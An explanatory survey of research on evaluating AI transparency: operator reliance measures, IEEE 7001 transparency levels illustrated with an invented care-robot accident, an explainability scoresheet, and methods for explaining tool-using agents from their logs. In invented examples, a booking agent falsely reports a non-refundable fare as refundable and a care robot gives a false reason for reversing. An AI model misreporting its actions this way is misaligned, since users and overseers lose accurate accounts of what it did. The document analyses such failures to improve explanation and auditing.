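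d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that people are better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. A more negative c means that they lean further towards agreeing. Suppose a new display raises H from 80% to 90% while F stays at 30%. Then d′ rises from 1.37 to 1.81, and c falls from −0.16 to −0.38. Operators catch no more errors than before, because F is unchanged, but a buyer who saw only the d′ figures might think that the display had helped them do so. The 2024 experiment also found higher d′ and a stronger tendency to agree.

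The researchers also told some students on each mission that the software was "highly" (90%) or "somewhat" (60%) confident. These labels made no overall difference because, when confidence was lower, students rejected more wrong recommendations but also more correct ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The display in the Mercado experiment instead named what was uncertain. A message like "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" gives an operator something to check, rather than only a reason to be warier.

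People might be more likely to read the details if they can choose when to see them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this idea in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), which reports two experiments with 73 and 88 students on a similar task. The students chose the detailed display on 41% of missions, and in the first experiment they chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult. But having the choice didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in the first experiment it raised their workload.

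The detailed display didn't improve overall accuracy in these experiments, even when everyone had to use it. In the first experiment, it raised acceptance of correct advice from 88% to 92% but didn't improve rejection of wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that the students didn't learn to use the detailed display because they switched displays between missions. But when they pooled all their group's experiments on this task, greater transparency improved accuracy and reduced decision time and workload.

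More detail can even make a display easier to use. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, gave 142 students one of three versions:

| Display | Average time for a correct decision | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No calculations | 14.2 seconds | 51 |
| Final scores only | 19.9 seconds | 59 |
| Final scores and how the software reached them | 15.7 seconds | 53 |

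The middle version was the slowest and most tiring to use. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the fullest display's advantage to its simple symbols. Another likely reason is that a student who sees only a final score has to redo the sum to check it, while one who sees the working can look for the missing rain symbol. A partial explanation can therefore take an operator more effort to use than a full one.

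Nearly all these participants were students who had learned the task that day. Studies of experts in more realistic simulations, such as nuclear plant control and ship navigation, have also generally found that transparency improves performance.

### Can people predict the agent or find its fault?

An operator can accept a good plan without understanding the agent, since she might have chosen the same plan herself. A stricter test is to hide the agent's next action and have her predict it, which measures simulatability.

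*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) collects several tests of this kind. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for good results. Nobody writes the rules it ends up following, so even its developers may not know them. The paper illustrates the tests with a small computer game in which a trained soldier protects farmers from skeletons.

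In next-action prediction, a participant studies an explanation of the soldier's behaviour and then predicts what the soldier will do in a given situation. The participant has to name π(s), where s is the situation and π is the agent's policy, the rule that turns situations into actions. In the example, the correct answer is that the soldier moves north, because a skeleton is threatening a farmer there. The test suits almost any agent with a short list of possible actions. But an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, and someone who can predict each action may still not know what goal they serve.

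Goal prediction tests that directly. The researchers train several versions of the agent with different rewards, such as protecting farmers, killing skeletons or dying as soon as possible, then ask participants which version they are watching. Since the researchers set the rewards, they know which goal each version was trained to pursue. They can also ask about the next few moves, such as whether the soldier is heading for the nearest bridge. These questions are more useful on long tasks, but sub-goals have no agreed definition, so someone has to label the answers by hand.

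In a fourth test, the participant looks for a change that would make the agent act differently. The new situation s′ should be as close to s as possible, with π(s′) ≠ π(s). In the game, moving the farmer three tiles closer would give the soldier time to attack the nearest skeleton first. In the harbour operator's case, a night camera would make the agent send Drone 1.

These tests have correct answers that are known or that researchers can agree on beforehand. They also limit what an explanation can contain. If an explanation states the agent's next action, it gives away the answer to a next-action prediction test. That test therefore can't fairly assess level 1 explanations in the SAT model, which mostly state what the agent is about to do.

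Guessing can also inflate scores. If the soldier moves north 60% of the time, a participant who always answers "north" scores 60% without understanding anything. One correction is to measure how much of the gap between 60% and a perfect score a participant closes. Someone who scores 75% has closed (75 − 60) ÷ (100 − 60), or 37.5%, of that gap. A control group that gets no explanation would be better still, because people can often predict an agent from common sense.

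Gyevnar and Towers intend these tests partly for debugging, but none of them involves finding a fault. After each mission, Gegoff and colleagues asked the students who could see the software's calculations whether those contained an error. On some missions an error led to the wrong recommendation. On others the error was too small to do so, and a student could correctly report it and still be right to accept the recommendation.

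Students answered correctly 93% of the time when the software recommended a vehicle and 94% when it showed only its calculations. This difference is tiny but statistically significant, and is consistent with people checking a little less once they have a recommendation. But they chose the right vehicle more often with a recommendation (89%) than without one (85%), so hiding it to make them think harder would have done more harm than good. The 93% may also overstate how well operators in the field would understand the software, because the students knew the question was coming after every mission, and operators have no such reminder.

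### Feeling informed

It is much easier to ask people whether an explanation was good. The best-known questionnaire is probably the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, by Robert Hoffman and others. It asks people to rate whether an explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful, among other things. Gyevnar and Towers accept that such ratings show what people prefer, but they object that researchers use them to claim success without testing whether the explanation achieved its purpose, and that the answers can change with the wording of a question or the mix of people answering.

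The vehicle experiments support this complaint. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied RoboLeader, an agent that suggested new routes for a convoy. One group of participants saw only RoboLeader's recommendation. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog ahead. A third saw the recommendation, the reason and how long ago the fog was reported.

In the first of two experiments, the group that saw only the reason did best and accepted the fewest bad suggestions. Adding the age of the report cancelled most of the benefit, perhaps because people didn't know how to interpret it, such as whether hour-old fog would still be there. Yet participants who also saw the age reported more trust in RoboLeader than those who saw only the reason, so Wright and colleagues would have picked the wrong display if they had relied on trust ratings.

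Gegoff and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. Students trusted the fullest display more than the one showing only final scores (2.6 against 2.1 out of 5) and found it more usable, but they didn't choose vehicles significantly more accurately with it. Ratings can also be too low. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of another interface based on the SAT model, usability appeared to fall when the interface showed uncertainty, while operators' performance improved. People may reasonably dislike seeing so much uncertainty, even when it helps them make better decisions.

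The best-known evidence from outside this field is a 2020 study by Buçinca and others, who compared ways of evaluating explanations from AI decision aids. People's performance on real decision tasks wasn't predicted by their ratings of trust and preference, or by their results on an artificial task where they predicted the AI's output from its explanation. The second finding weakens the case for replacing questionnaires with prediction tests. How well someone predicts an agent's behavior is a good measure of whether they understand it, but an operator's employer would still have to check that this understanding leads to better decisions.

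In *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Rosenfeld (2021) goes further and doubts studies with people in general. He cites an experiment with 3,800 participants in which more detailed explanations made performance worse, and he warns that users may be happy with an unfaithful explanation. He prefers to measure the explanation itself, for instance by counting its rules. His warning about satisfaction is sound, but the result he cites is a reason to keep testing people, because nobody could have learned from the explanations alone that the extra detail would do harm.

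### Approving, correcting or following

The harbour operator's task determines how much of this information she needs. If she has to approve each plan, the reasons matter most, because she can compare them with what she knows. For urgent situations, Chen and colleagues suggest showing the action and the likely result without the reasons. That looks risky for her, because "Drone 2, six minutes, 90% chance of success" is quick to read but doesn't show her that the agent has no information about the helicopters. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested the suggestion.

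A full explanation won't make up for a lack of time either. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which transparency didn't offset the harm from severe time pressure or a second task. A display for urgent decisions could instead give the one reason that separates the two best options, here the missing night camera, and name the information the agent used. Tests of the display should use the real job's time limit. Students had 24 to 30 seconds to decide in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments, and 60 seconds in Gegoff and colleagues'.

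An operator needs to understand a plan in more detail to correct it than to approve it. Suppose the agent sends Drone 2 on a longer route because of a no-fly zone that the harbour authority lifted an hour ago. The operator has to see that the no-fly zone affected the route, and she needs a way to remove it from the plan. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes military interfaces that let operators revise the constraints behind a plan and ask for the rationale. Counting acceptances and rejections can't show whether these features help operators correct plans. Experimenters would have to let operators change the plan and then score the revised plan, including cases where an operator replaces one mistake with another.

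A soldier walking beside the supply robot mainly needs to know which way it will turn and when it will stop, since he doesn't approve or correct its route. A light on its side might be enough to tell him. Next-action prediction is a good measure for him because it tests what he actually has to do. Gyevnar and Towers also propose counting conflicts, such as when two teammates block each other's way or try to do the same job. For the soldier, that count would probably be more informative than any question about why the robot chose its route.

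## A care robot after an accident: transparency levels for each audience

The operator of unmanned vehicles can ask about a plan while there is still time to change it. After an accident, people have to work out what a machine did, and many of them weren't there.

In an invented example, a care robot brings Arthur, who is 83, his afternoon tea. As his daughter Helen comes down the hallway, the robot suddenly reverses, knocks Arthur over and breaks his hip. Its battery has dropped below 10%, so it is returning to its charger. It doesn't detect Arthur because he has hung a towel on its frame, covering the rear sensor.

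Arthur, the robot's user, wants to know why it reversed and how to stop it from doing it again. Helen, a bystander, would have benefited from a warning that the robot moves without orders, and she may want to know whether its cameras filmed her. The certifier who approved the robot needs to see how the manufacturer tested it, including whether anyone tested it with the sensor covered. The accident investigator needs a timed record of what the robot sensed, decided and did. If Arthur sues, the court's expert has to interpret the investigator's findings and judge whether the manufacturer should have foreseen that a towel might cover the sensor.

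### A scale for each audience

IEEE 7001-2021 is a transparency standard with a separate scale for each of these five audiences. IEEE, an international association of engineers, authorised work on it in 2016 and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). It applies to software as well as machines, and IEEE gives care robots, diagnostic systems and chatbots as examples.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains how the working group designed the standard, which was called P7001 in draft. The paper defines transparency as access to information that is honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form that is meaningful to its audience. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

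Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Every level above 0 is a requirement, and the assessor only decides whether the system demonstrably meets it. The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed system of the time already offered or could easily add. Some of the higher levels required techniques that were still research topics.

Schor, Norval and colleagues reproduce the levels for users in a study of designers, *Mind The Gap* (2024). The right-hand column applies them to Arthur's robot:

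| Level | What the user gets | For Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no information | Nothing |
| 1 | Accessible information on how the system works, with scenarios | A manual with a warning to keep the rear sensor clear |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A simulation in which he covers the sensor and sees the result |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity | "I was going back to my charger." |
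| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of what the system does in a given situation | An answer to "What would you do if I stood behind you?" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | A spoken warning before it reverses, louder because he is hard of hearing |

A lower level can be more useful than a higher one. The manual could have prevented Arthur's accident, while the level 3 explanation would have come too late. A robot can also meet a higher user level without meeting the lower ones, because a designer may offer the simulation instead of the manual. An assessor therefore has to list every level the robot meets, not just the highest.

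For the general public, level 1 requires a robot to make clear that it is a machine, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. Certifiers start with documents on the design and testing. At higher levels they may get source code and whatever else they need to repeat the tests. The levels for lawyers and expert witnesses mostly concern the manufacturer, for example whether it has assessed ethical risks and kept records of its decisions.

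### What the investigator can recover

The investigator's levels are cumulative. Winfield and colleagues give this version for robots, again with Arthur's case added:

| Level | What the robot must have | What the investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Only what witnesses remember |
| 1 | A device that records and replays the scene around it | The robot reversed while Arthur was behind it |
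| 2 | A timed log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements | Nobody told it to reverse, and the rear sensor missed him |
| 3 | A log in an existing open or industry format that also includes high-level decisions | It had switched from "deliver tea" to "go to charger" |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions in the log | Its battery was below 10% |
| 5 | Tools for visualising the log | A replay of its path beside the sensor readings |

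At Level 4, the log starts to include information about why the robot did something. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes crashes of driverless cars with only simple data recorders, from which investigators could learn what went wrong but not why.

In 2021 there was no general recording format for robots. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft of one, modelled on aircraft flight recorders. It has a field for each decision and the reason for it. But apart from housekeeping data such as the time and a checksum, every field in the robot's operating record is optional, so a manufacturer could follow the draft and still leave out the battery level, the decision and the reason. The recorder also overwrites its oldest entries when it is full, so someone needs to copy the data from Arthur's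 robot before it goes back to work.

Investigators need witnesses even when a robot keeps a good log. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) work through a fictional case in which an elderly woman, Rose, falls in her kitchen and her robot fails to raise the alarm. The robot's recorder has no entry for the fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub, that its camera data were faulty, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. The investigators learn the probable cause of the faulty data from the cleaner, who wiped the whole robot with disinfectant every week.

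They then link causes to effects by asking whether the effect would have happened without the cause. Rose had forgotten to wear her alarm bracelet, but it would probably have failed anyway because it also sent its signal through the hub. The investigators' first recommendation is therefore a backup connection for the robot, and reminding Rose about her bracelet is fifth.

A staged accident shows how much can depend on a single missing reading. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) had volunteers act out a warehouse scene in which a worker wearing a powered suit scuffles with a colleague, who falls. Later, a box drops on the worker's face. Two volunteer investigators, who hadn't seen the events, interviewed the witnesses and read the suit's log.

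The investigators were confident about the second accident because every reading had dropped to zero when the suit lost power. They were right, as the script called for cutting the power. For the scuffle, the log showed no movement of the suit's arms, which suggested that the wearer hadn't pushed his colleague. But the investigators had little confidence in this conclusion because a fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the log. This was only one staged event, but both accidents involved the same recorder, so a transparency level based on its features would have been the same for both.

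The court's expert in Arthur's case might have to get the log from somewhere other than the accident investigation if robot investigations adopted a rule from aviation. Under that rule, investigators may use the information they collect in major accident investigations only to improve safety, and lawyers can't use it to pursue claims. This encourages witnesses to speak openly.

### Specifying levels and checking them

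IEEE 7001 has two procedures. Before or during design, a company uses a System Transparency Specification to decide which levels a product needs. In a System Transparency Assessment, someone checks which levels an existing product meets. Winfield and colleagues want an assessment of ethical risks to determine the levels a product needs, much as bank supervisors ask for more explanation where the stakes are higher.

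They illustrate the specification with nextVac, a fictional company that plans a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes. Their example ends before anyone builds the robot. The third column below is an invented assessment of the finished product:

| Audience | Specified levels | Assessed levels | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | 1 | The interactive guide |
| General public | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | Nothing |
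| Certifiers | 3 | 3 | Nothing |
| Investigators | 3 | 2 | High-level decisions in the log |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | 4 | Nothing |

If the robot trips a nurse, the investigator can see that it turned left, but not whether it was cleaning, avoiding something or returning to its dock. The company now knows to make these decisions visible before it sells the robot.

The company also has to justify the levels it leaves out. It decides against recording reasons because the vacuum cleaner has few behaviours and doesn't learn. That seems reasonable, but it would be a poor argument for Arthur's robot, which chooses between competing tasks around a frail man.

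Winfield and colleagues assess RoboTED, a fictional talking teddy bear with cameras for eyes. It meets levels 1 and 2 for parents and children, level 1 for the public, and level 2 for each of the other audiences. An earlier risk assessment had found that the toy had no data log, which would have made accidents almost impossible to investigate. Winfield and colleagues assume that the manufacturer has since added one when they rate the toy at level 2 for investigators.

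A product complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for a single audience. In principle, Arthur's robot could comply because it comes with a manual, even if it records nothing. Winfield and colleagues accept that calling a system "compliant" without giving its levels would be misleading.

### A scoresheet without a score

In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) say IEEE 7001 has too little detail on explanations. They propose a one-page form that buyers can use to compare systems and developers can use to set requirements. It begins with whether the source code and training data are available, and whether there is access to the developers and trusted experts in the field.

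**Veracity** here means faithfulness. The assessor rates the reliability of the explanations as low or high, or as not applicable if the system doesn't explain individual decisions. The assessor also records what the developers did to make the explanations reliable. Explanations can be rated high if they come directly from the module that made the decision or from a log of what it did. If a separate model produces them, someone has to check that they match the real reasons for the decision.

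**Global explanations** cover how the system works and how well. For Arthur's robot, this would include its structure, performance and risks, and when it should not be used. If the robot learned from data, the assessor also looks for where the data came from and how the developers prepared it.

For **local explanations**, the assessor notes whether people can get versions suited to their needs, whether they can ask for more detail, and whether the explanation includes the system's confidence. The assessor also notes the explanation's scope, meaning how far it applies to other cases. "I return to my charger below 10%, unless I'm carrying a hot drink" has a clearer scope than "My battery was low."

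**Concepts** are the terms the system uses in its explanations, such as features, beliefs, goals, actions and preferences. For example, "My battery was at 9%" expresses a belief, and "I wanted to reach the charger" expresses a goal. Winikoff and colleagues include concepts because people explain their own behaviour in similar terms, which may make a robot's explanations easier to follow.

**Question types** draw on the XAI question bank, with boxes for why, why not, what if, "how to be" (what would produce a different result) and "how to still be" (what could change without affecting the result). There are also boxes for contrastive questions and for questions about what the robot will do.

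**Automation** records whether the system generates the explanation, helps a person construct it, or leaves all the work to the person.

The form gives no total score because Winikoff and colleagues want buyers to see when a system lacks something crucial. A total would let a long list of question types make up for explanations that nobody can trust. They object that an earlier method by Robert Hoffman and others reduces each system to one number from 1 to 7. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) instead uses an "explainability card", which combines a description of the explanation method with measurements of how well it performs.

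### Two descriptions of one medical system

An appendix to IEEE 7001 gives the example of an AI system that helps clinicians with diagnosis. According to Winikoff and colleagues, the clinicians need interactive information on how the system works and the ability to ask it "why" and "what if". That corresponds to user levels 1 to 4.

Winikoff and colleagues say their form would also require a hospital to find out how the system produces its explanations and whether they match the actual reasons. The hospital would record whether clinicians can question an explanation further, how confident the system is, and which patients the explanation applies to. A clinician might want to ask why the system suggested pneumonia rather than heart failure, or what finding would have changed its recommendation, and the form has boxes for both questions.

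These additions would have been useful in the trials of diagnostic aids, where doctors often followed convincing explanations of wrong advice. But a hospital that used only the scoresheet would miss the warnings to bystanders, evidence for certifiers and recorders for investigators that IEEE 7001 covers. Winikoff and colleagues left out the recorder because a system can give explanations without one, but after an accident those explanations are hard to check without a log.

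### Scoring six systems

Winikoff and colleagues completed the form for six very different systems:

| System | Explanations of individual decisions | Are they reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, recommending things to do in a city | Automatic, for a range of questions | Nothing shows that they are |
| Generator of medical images | None, only a confidence level | No explanations to check |
| Planner for a service robot | For a range of questions, but developers construct them by hand | Yes, they come from the planner's log |
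| Simulated search-and-rescue drones | Automatic, for a range of questions | Yes, they come from the system's log |
| Teams of agents trained by reinforcement learning | Automatic, but about likely behaviour | Yes, they come from the trained model |
| Taxi scheduler | By hand for its planner, none for its deep-learning module | Yes, for the planner only |

The results distinguish systems that a single score might have rated similarly. ChatGPT answered more readily than Winikoff and colleagues had expected, but they had no evidence that its answers reflected its real reasons. The service robot, the closest of the six to Arthur's robot because its jobs include serving hot coffee, has the opposite problem. Its reasons can be found, but a developer has to go through its log to find them. An investigator could wait for that, but Arthur could hardly do so every time the robot puzzled him.

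A tick also leaves out how good an answer is. When Winikoff and colleagues asked ChatGPT why it hadn't recommended a particular gelato café, it praised the café's desserts and location and suggested adding it to the trip. It never gave a reason for leaving the café out. (ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then.)

Some systems didn't fit the form neatly. The agents trained by reinforcement learning answer questions such as "When do the agents do this?", which Winikoff and colleagues had to interpret as a kind of "how to be" question. The taxi scheduler needs either margin notes or a separate form for each module. A language-model agent with a dozen tools could need many margin notes.

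### Why the levels can't be averaged

Averaging transparency levels across audiences can mislead a buyer comparing two care robots. Suppose Robot A reaches level 4 for users and level 1 for investigators, while Robot B reaches level 2 for both. A has the higher average, 2.5 compared with 2, even though B is more transparent to investigators.

But the levels only put the requirements in order and don't measure how far apart they are, so the winner depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. If IEEE had labelled the same steps 1, 4, 5 and 6 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4, their order would be unchanged, but A would average 3.5 and B would average 4. The average also combines different kinds of requirements, because level 2 means a training simulation for Arthur and an ethical risk assessment for the court's expert.

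Winfield and colleagues avoid this by reporting each audience separately. The scoresheet also avoids it, although a careless buyer could still count the ticks.

### When the robot gives the wrong reason

Suppose Arthur asks his robot why it reversed, and it replies, "I moved back to let your daughter pass." The answer is false, but Arthur believes it because his daughter, Helen, was in the hallway. He therefore hangs the towel back on the sensor.

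The definition of transparency in IEEE 7001 rules out false information, so this answer shouldn't count. But level 3 only describes a function that gives an explanation, so an assessor could press the button, hear a sensible explanation and pass the robot.

The scoresheet deals with this objection better because the assessor has to address veracity directly. Winikoff and colleagues suggest looking for two situations where the system behaves differently but its explanation mentions only factors common to both. The assessor could put Helen in the hallway twice, once with the robot's battery at 9% and once at 60%. If the robot reverses only at 9% and still gives Helen as the reason, its explanation has left out the battery level, which made the difference.

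However, the form doesn't require this test. An assessor may ask the developers how the explanations work, and the developers have a reason to sound confident after their robot has broken someone's hip. There is also no rule for how many such tests an explanation must pass to earn a high mark.

A high mark can also mislead an investigator. The explanations from the agents trained by reinforcement learning reliably describe what the agents are likely to do, but they aren't based on a particular run. The investigator of Arthur's accident needs to know what the robot did that afternoon.

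### People don't stay in one audience

Helen was a bystander when the robot hit her father. She became a user a week later, when she set its timetable from her phone, and she may help the family's lawyer if they sue. Hoffman, Klein and colleagues (2021), in *The Stakeholder Playbook for Explaining AI Systems*, interviewed people who develop or use AI and found that the interviewees held several roles at once. The researchers therefore consider the idea of a "stakeholder" misleading and prefer to talk about roles.

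The five scales are still useful, because Helen can consult whichever one fits what she is doing. But it's a problem if a manufacturer decides what she may see based on the group she belongs to. *Beyond expertise and roles* (2021) proposes describing what people know separately from what they need. If Helen is an engineer, she might want to read the log even though she counts as a member of the public on IEEE's list.

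The scoresheet partly addresses this objection. Its boxes aren't sorted by audience, because Winikoff and colleagues agree that the boundaries are unclear. But the assessor still has to identify the people concerned and their goals before filling it in, because a description of the robot adequate for Arthur won't be adequate for its certifier.

### Who uses them, and would two assessors agree?

There is little evidence that designers use either proposal. Winikoff and colleagues say nobody else has used their scoresheet. One or more of them had worked on at least three of the six systems they scored, and an outsider might have found the forms harder to complete.

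The best evidence on IEEE 7001 comes from Schor and colleagues, who surveyed 40 people who design algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them in late 2021. Eighteen of the 22 didn't use standards when designing the parts of a system that users see. Each interviewee also considered one of user levels 1 to 3 in one of the standard's own examples, a credit-scoring system or a video site that moderates content. Four thought the level was appropriate, eleven thought so only under certain conditions, and seven didn't. One objected that someone refused credit needs to know what to do next, which none of the three levels guarantees.

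The survey also casts some doubt on IEEE's expectation that each level is harder to provide than the last. Half of the respondents thought level 2 was difficult, compared with 35% for level 3 and 39% for level 4. About 30 people, mostly in Europe, gave these opinions before IEEE published the standard, so they may not represent designers today.

The standard remains active and is free to download. Winfield and colleagues hoped it would lead to versions for particular fields, such as healthcare. IEEE's page lists no current projects for the group that wrote the standard, though another group could take up the work.

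There doesn't seem to be a published study in which two people independently assess the same system with either method. One of Schor's interviewees, a software engineer with 30 years' experience, concluded that he couldn't decide whether a designer had provided the "accessible information" that level 1 requires, because the requirement doesn't specify who the users are, what they need to know or whether they have a disability. The scoresheet has a similar weakness, since the assessor must judge whether a description is "adequate".

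*From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), a guideline for writing explainability requirements, recommends measurable criteria such as times, counts and percentages. For Arthur's robot, a manufacturer could require that after ten minutes with the manual, nine out of ten residents can say what the robot does when its battery runs low. Two assessors would be much more likely to agree on whether that requirement was met than on what counts as "accessible".

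Researchers could then measure the agreement, but they would have to correct for chance. Suppose two assessors judge whether 20 robots meet user level 1. They both pass 14, both fail 2, and disagree about 4, with each of them passing 16 in total. They agree on 80% of the robots, which sounds good. But two people who each passed 80% at random would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the share of the remaining gap that they close:

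κ = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

So the assessors' agreement on the easiest level of the scale would be only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect.

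## A language-model agent using tools: explaining a whole run from its log

An agent that runs on a language model usually produces an execution trace as it works, whereas a care robot needs a special recorder. Someone still has to turn the trace into an explanation and then evaluate that explanation.

In an invented example, Nadia asks an agent to book a refundable flight from Manchester to Lisbon on 14 May for under £250. *From Features to Actions* writes a run like this as a sequence of states, actions and observations:

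τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here s is the agent's state, which includes the request and everything it has read so far, a is the action it takes, and o is what it gets back. Nadia's run is short:

| Step | State | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nadia's request | Search for flights | Basic £140; Flex £210, free date changes; Premium £320, refundable |
| 1 | The request and the three fares | Book the Flex fare | Booking confirmed |
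| 2 | All of the above | Tell Nadia, "I've booked you a refundable ticket for £210" | The run ends |

A week later Nadia cancels, and the airline keeps her money. The only fare listed as refundable was over her limit, so the agent should have asked her what to do.

As in the boiler case, a feature attribution for the final output could be perfectly faithful and still miss the mistake, because the agent made it a step earlier, when it paid for a fare without checking the terms. In a longer run, the mistake could be fifty steps earlier.

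### Checking a run against a rubric

*From Features to Actions* tests attribution on a task that suits it, sorting job adverts into IT and non-IT. The researchers altered the data slightly and checked whether the features kept the same order of importance. The rank correlation was 0.86 for a simple linear model and 0.61 for a small neural network, where 1 would mean that the order never changed.

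They then examined agents on 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight, and 33 tasks that required searching the web. GPT-5 checked each trace against a rubric of six criteria, including whether the agent chose suitable tools, recovered from errors and kept a consistent picture of the situation. GPT-5 was not told whether the agent had succeeded.

Inconsistent state tracking was the clearest sign of failure on the airline tasks. An agent has this fault if, for example, it changes a booking's date and later acts on the old one. GPT-5 found the fault in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with the fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it.

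The evidence for this is thin. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and the researchers looked at six criteria, which makes it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance. On the web tasks, the fault was slightly less common in failed runs than in successful ones, but only two web runs succeeded, so that comparison is very weak evidence.

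The paper reduces each airline run to six yes-or-no flags, trains a model to predict success from them, and calculates Shapley values for that model. These values show which flags matter most across all the runs, but they can't show where a particular run went wrong, because the paper doesn't apply attribution to the agents' individual steps. The paper's two main numbers aren't comparable, since 0.86 measures how stable an explanation is and 2.7 measures how often a fault accompanies failure.

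### Does finding the fault measure the explanation?

The rubric scores the agent's conduct, so Nadia can't use the score to judge whether to believe the agent's explanation. An agent could mishandle her booking and then explain exactly what it had done, or book the right ticket and give a false account of how it chose.

A rubric flag can still serve as a short explanation of a failure, such as "the agent booked without checking the refund terms". It then needs a test of its own. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, propose one based on replaying the run. A computer restores the situation just before the supposed mistake, replaces the agent's action with a better one, and lets the same agent continue. It does this five times. It also replays the original action five times, because an agent sometimes recovers on its own:

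causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

Suppose a developer blames the booking step and replaces it with a request for the fare rules. If the agent then handles Nadia's request properly in four of five continuations, compared with one of five after the original action, the repair raises the success rate by 60 percentage points.

Canale and Soulis gave 13 language models 62 failed runs from the simulated back office of an online shop. Grok 4.7 had the highest average repair, at 51 points, but no two models differed by a statistically significant amount. There were five failures that no model could repair.

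Most earlier studies instead counted a diagnosis as correct if it located the failure at the same step as a human or another model had. Canale and Soulis scored each model by how often it chose the same step as most other models, and found a correlation of only 0.43 between this score and the model's ability to repair runs. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, matching most other models on 87% of the failures, but ranked eighth at repairing them. Agreement about where a run failed is therefore weak evidence that a diagnosis is useful. A successful repair shows that changing a step would have helped, but an earlier step may still have caused the problem.

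### From a trace to an explanation

Developers want a repair, but Nadia mainly wants to know what happened to her ticket. Vineis and colleagues designed their method for users like her.

The method first splits the goal into requirements that someone could check separately. Nadia's are a flight from Manchester to Lisbon on 14 May, a price under £250 and a refundable fare.

For each requirement, it then infers from the agent's next action whether the agent is treating the requirement as met, and records the result. After the search, the agent books the Flex fare, which implies that the agent is treating "refundable" as met.

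It also records what evidence the trace contains. This evidence can be external, from the tools (such as a search result), or internal, from the agent (such as its notes or the values it enters into a tool). A language model proposes these entries and points to the part of the trace that supports each one. Ordinary code then removes any entry whose pointer leads to nothing or to the wrong kind of evidence. An optional check tests whether the cited text implies the requirement. For example, an entry that cites "free date changes" as evidence for "refundable" would fail.

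Code then combines the three answers into one of eight labels. The last column applies them to the refund requirement:

| Acts as if met? | Internal evidence? | External evidence? | Label | In Nadia's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully Grounded | The search lists the fare as refundable, the agent notes this, and it books |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self Grounded | Only the agent's own note supports the booking |
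| Yes | No | Yes | Externally Grounded | The search lists the fare as refundable, and the agent books without comment |
| No | No | No | Genuine Gap | The agent has no evidence and keeps looking |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | The agent has no evidence and books anyway |
| No | Yes | No | Missed Internal Evidence | The agent has noted that the fare is refundable but keeps looking |
| No | No | Yes | Missed External Evidence | The search lists the fare as refundable, but the agent keeps looking |
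| No | Yes | Yes | Missed Recognition | The agent has both kinds of evidence but keeps looking |

The method treats the first four as consistent and the last four as mismatches. The agent wrote no notes before booking, so the label is Ungrounded.

Finally, a language model writes the explanation from this structured report and may mention only what the report contains. Nadia might read, "The agent booked the Flex fare as refundable, but nothing in the search results showed that it was."

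Suppose the agent had written "Flex fares are refundable" in its notes before booking. The ticket and the mistake would be the same, but the label would change to Self Grounded, which counts as consistent. Writing down a false assumption would therefore be enough to remove the mismatch. Accepting only external evidence would be safer for facts about the outside world, such as an airline's refund terms. A developer could easily add that rule because the method already separates the two kinds of evidence.

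The labels also don't show whether the agent was right; Vineis and colleagues say they explain the process and don't judge the answer. The booking would still be Ungrounded even if Flex fares turned out to be refundable. If the search tool had wrongly listed the fare as refundable, the booking would be grounded, but Nadia would still lose her money.

### How good were the explanations?

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions, most of them with tools such as web search and a calculator. For 32 of these traces, covering 12 questions, a person also built the structured report by hand. The method's reports matched 82% of the person's entries on average, where an entry counted as wrong if any detail differed. When a language model filled in the whole report in one go, only 6% matched.

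The match was lowest, at 64%, for an agent whose published traces contain mostly its reasoning and no explicit tool calls. A method that relies only on the trace can't recover information missing from it.

The researchers then compared three ways of writing the explanation: the full method, the same writing step applied to the report that a language model had filled in, and a language model summarising the raw trace directly. The table gives the share of positive ratings, first from people and then from an LLM judge:

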